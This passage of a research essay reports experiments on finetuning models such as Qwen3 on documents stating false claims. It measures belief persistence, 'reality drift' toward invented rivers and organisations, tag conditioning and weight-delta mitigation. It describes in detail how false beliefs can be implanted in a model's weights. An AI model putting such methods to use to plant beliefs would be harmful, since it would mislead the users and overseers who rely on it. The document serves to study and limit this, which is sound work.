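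A model might also stop representing a fact as false without accepting it as knowledge. After two rebuttals from the user, the original Qwen still held a false fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained one did in 47%. A further stage of training that penalised any mention of the tag raised this to 55%, though the researchers warn that it may only have taught the model to stop naming its source. Models trained on documents about a single fact still resisted challenges better.

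### Invented rivers that seem real

Training on documents that contain false claims can also affect beliefs that the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether real things, such as the Irrawaddy River, and invented ones, such as the Ondari River, were real or fictional. The prompts contained no false facts. The score is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so a model that distinguished them perfectly would score 1.

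| Model | Separation | Probability that an invented thing is real |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.938 | 0.8% |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | 0.620 | 34.3% |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | 0.842 | 11.6% |

Confidence in real things stayed at about 95% in all three, so the separation fell because the models became more confident in invented things. The second row averages 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents. The model in the third row saw about fifty times as many documents but lost much less of the separation. It may have learned from the tag that unusual claims apply only when the prompt supplies them. But its training also included true facts and ordinary questions, which could have helped on their own. The gap between 0.938 and 0.842 is small enough that it could partly reflect the choice of names.

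Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this effect reality drift in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents that described unusual habits in AI models, with invented organisations as background. The model's probability that the fictional Tyrell Corporation was real rose from 3% to 53%, and its probability that Harry Potter was real rose from 1% to 55%.

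They reduced the drift by training an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to act as an assistant. They then added the resulting change in weights, Δ, to the finished assistant's weights:

new weights = assistant weights + Δ

With this method, belief in the Tyrell Corporation reached only 18% and belief in Harry Potter 25%, while the model believed in the invented organisations from its documents as firmly as before. This suggests that much of the drift comes from disturbing what the assistant had already learned, and that a model can accept specific false claims without believing everything else too readily.

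Probes showed a different kind of drift. After ordinary training, their reality scores for made-up things rose only slightly, from 45% to 50%, while their scores for real things fell from 76% to 60%. Both measurements show a weaker distinction between real and made-up things, but they suggest different reasons for it. A higher probability of the word "real" is therefore not enough to show that a model has come to believe the Ondari River exists.

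### Fiction and labels in the training text

Models must have been trained on a great deal of text about Hogwarts and Gotham, but in Sutradhar and Roger's study, Qwen3-8B gave well-known fictional things an average probability of only 0.2% of being real before any further training. Training on fiction does not by itself make a model believe it. The original training data also contain reviews, encyclopaedia entries and interviews that identify these places as fictional, and a set of invented documents about one false claim has no such text.

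A label inside a document might do the same work, but the way models train gives some reason for doubt. A model learns to reduce the loss

loss = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)

When a model is trained on a document that reads "The following is false: cakes bake at 450°F", it can reduce its loss by making "450" more probable after "cakes bake at" in any context, or only when the label comes first. Training on this document doesn't favour the second solution unless other documents show what follows "cakes bake at" without the label.

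Experiments with neutral tags suggest that models can learn such conditions, though with drawbacks. Nutter and colleagues put a meaningless marker before each training document. Without the marker at test time, the average probability the model gave to made-up things being real fell from 59% to 28%, but the model also showed the intended behaviour less often. Sutradhar and Roger found that after training on tagged documents alone, false facts still appeared in answers given without a tag. To limit this, they had to add ordinary questions, answered by the original model, to the training data.

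None of these markers identified a document as false or fictional, and there is little direct evidence about labels that do. Slocum and colleagues report that document training still worked when models had information about the technique, so information that it may have learned falsehoods does not reliably protect a model. They also cite earlier work suggesting that models favour claims that appear often or come from sources that look trustworthy, which would give a label some influence.

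Researchers could test this directly by inventing a river and training three separate models on documents that describe it equally often: one on news reports, one on fictional stories, and one on articles that call every claim about it false. If training keeps supposed content separate from what a model treats as true, only the model trained on news reports should later generate answers that treat the river as real, although all three should be able to describe what their documents claimed.

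### When containment holds

For any false claim that a model has asserted in a role, researchers can ask the same question three times: during the role, after the role has clearly ended, and in a new conversation. The cake claim would give these patterns:

| What has happened | During the role | After the role ends | In a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is only playing a part | 450°F | 350°F | 350°F |
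| Containment has failed within the context | 450°F | 450°F | 350°F |
| The weights have changed | 450°F | 450°F | 450°F |

The two models arguing about consciousness fit the first row, as far as the probe can detect. The chakras conversation falls between the first and second rows because its scores had only partly recovered. Document training produces the result in the third row for reasonably plausible claims. Character training remains unclassified because the tests kept the persona's prompt in place.

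Within a context, a model seems most likely to keep supposed content separate from what it treats as true when the text marks the content as a story or the prompt as its source, and when the question comes after the pretence has ended. This separation is least certain when the model has argued for a claim in its own voice and the question comes in the same exchange. More capable models may not be better at maintaining it. In the Gemma family, conversations hardly changed the 4-billion-parameter model's scores, changed the 12-billion model's scores more, and changed the 27-billion model's scores most. Larger models generally adapt more to what they read, which should also make them better at following a supposition.

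A model trained on a supposed claim is more likely to treat it as true if the claim is plausible and repeated across many kinds of document. Tags and ordinary examples limit where the model applies the claim, and a model with strong prior knowledge can still reject it in some settings.

The model trained on tagged facts combines the two kinds of failure. Its weights contain a general tendency to accept any claim in the tag, while the particular false claim exists only in the prompt. A new conversation without the tag would remove the claim but leave the tendency. The training also appears to have weakened the model's recognition of falsehood more widely. When the system prompt contained simple false statements with no tag, the count of falsity words fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones.
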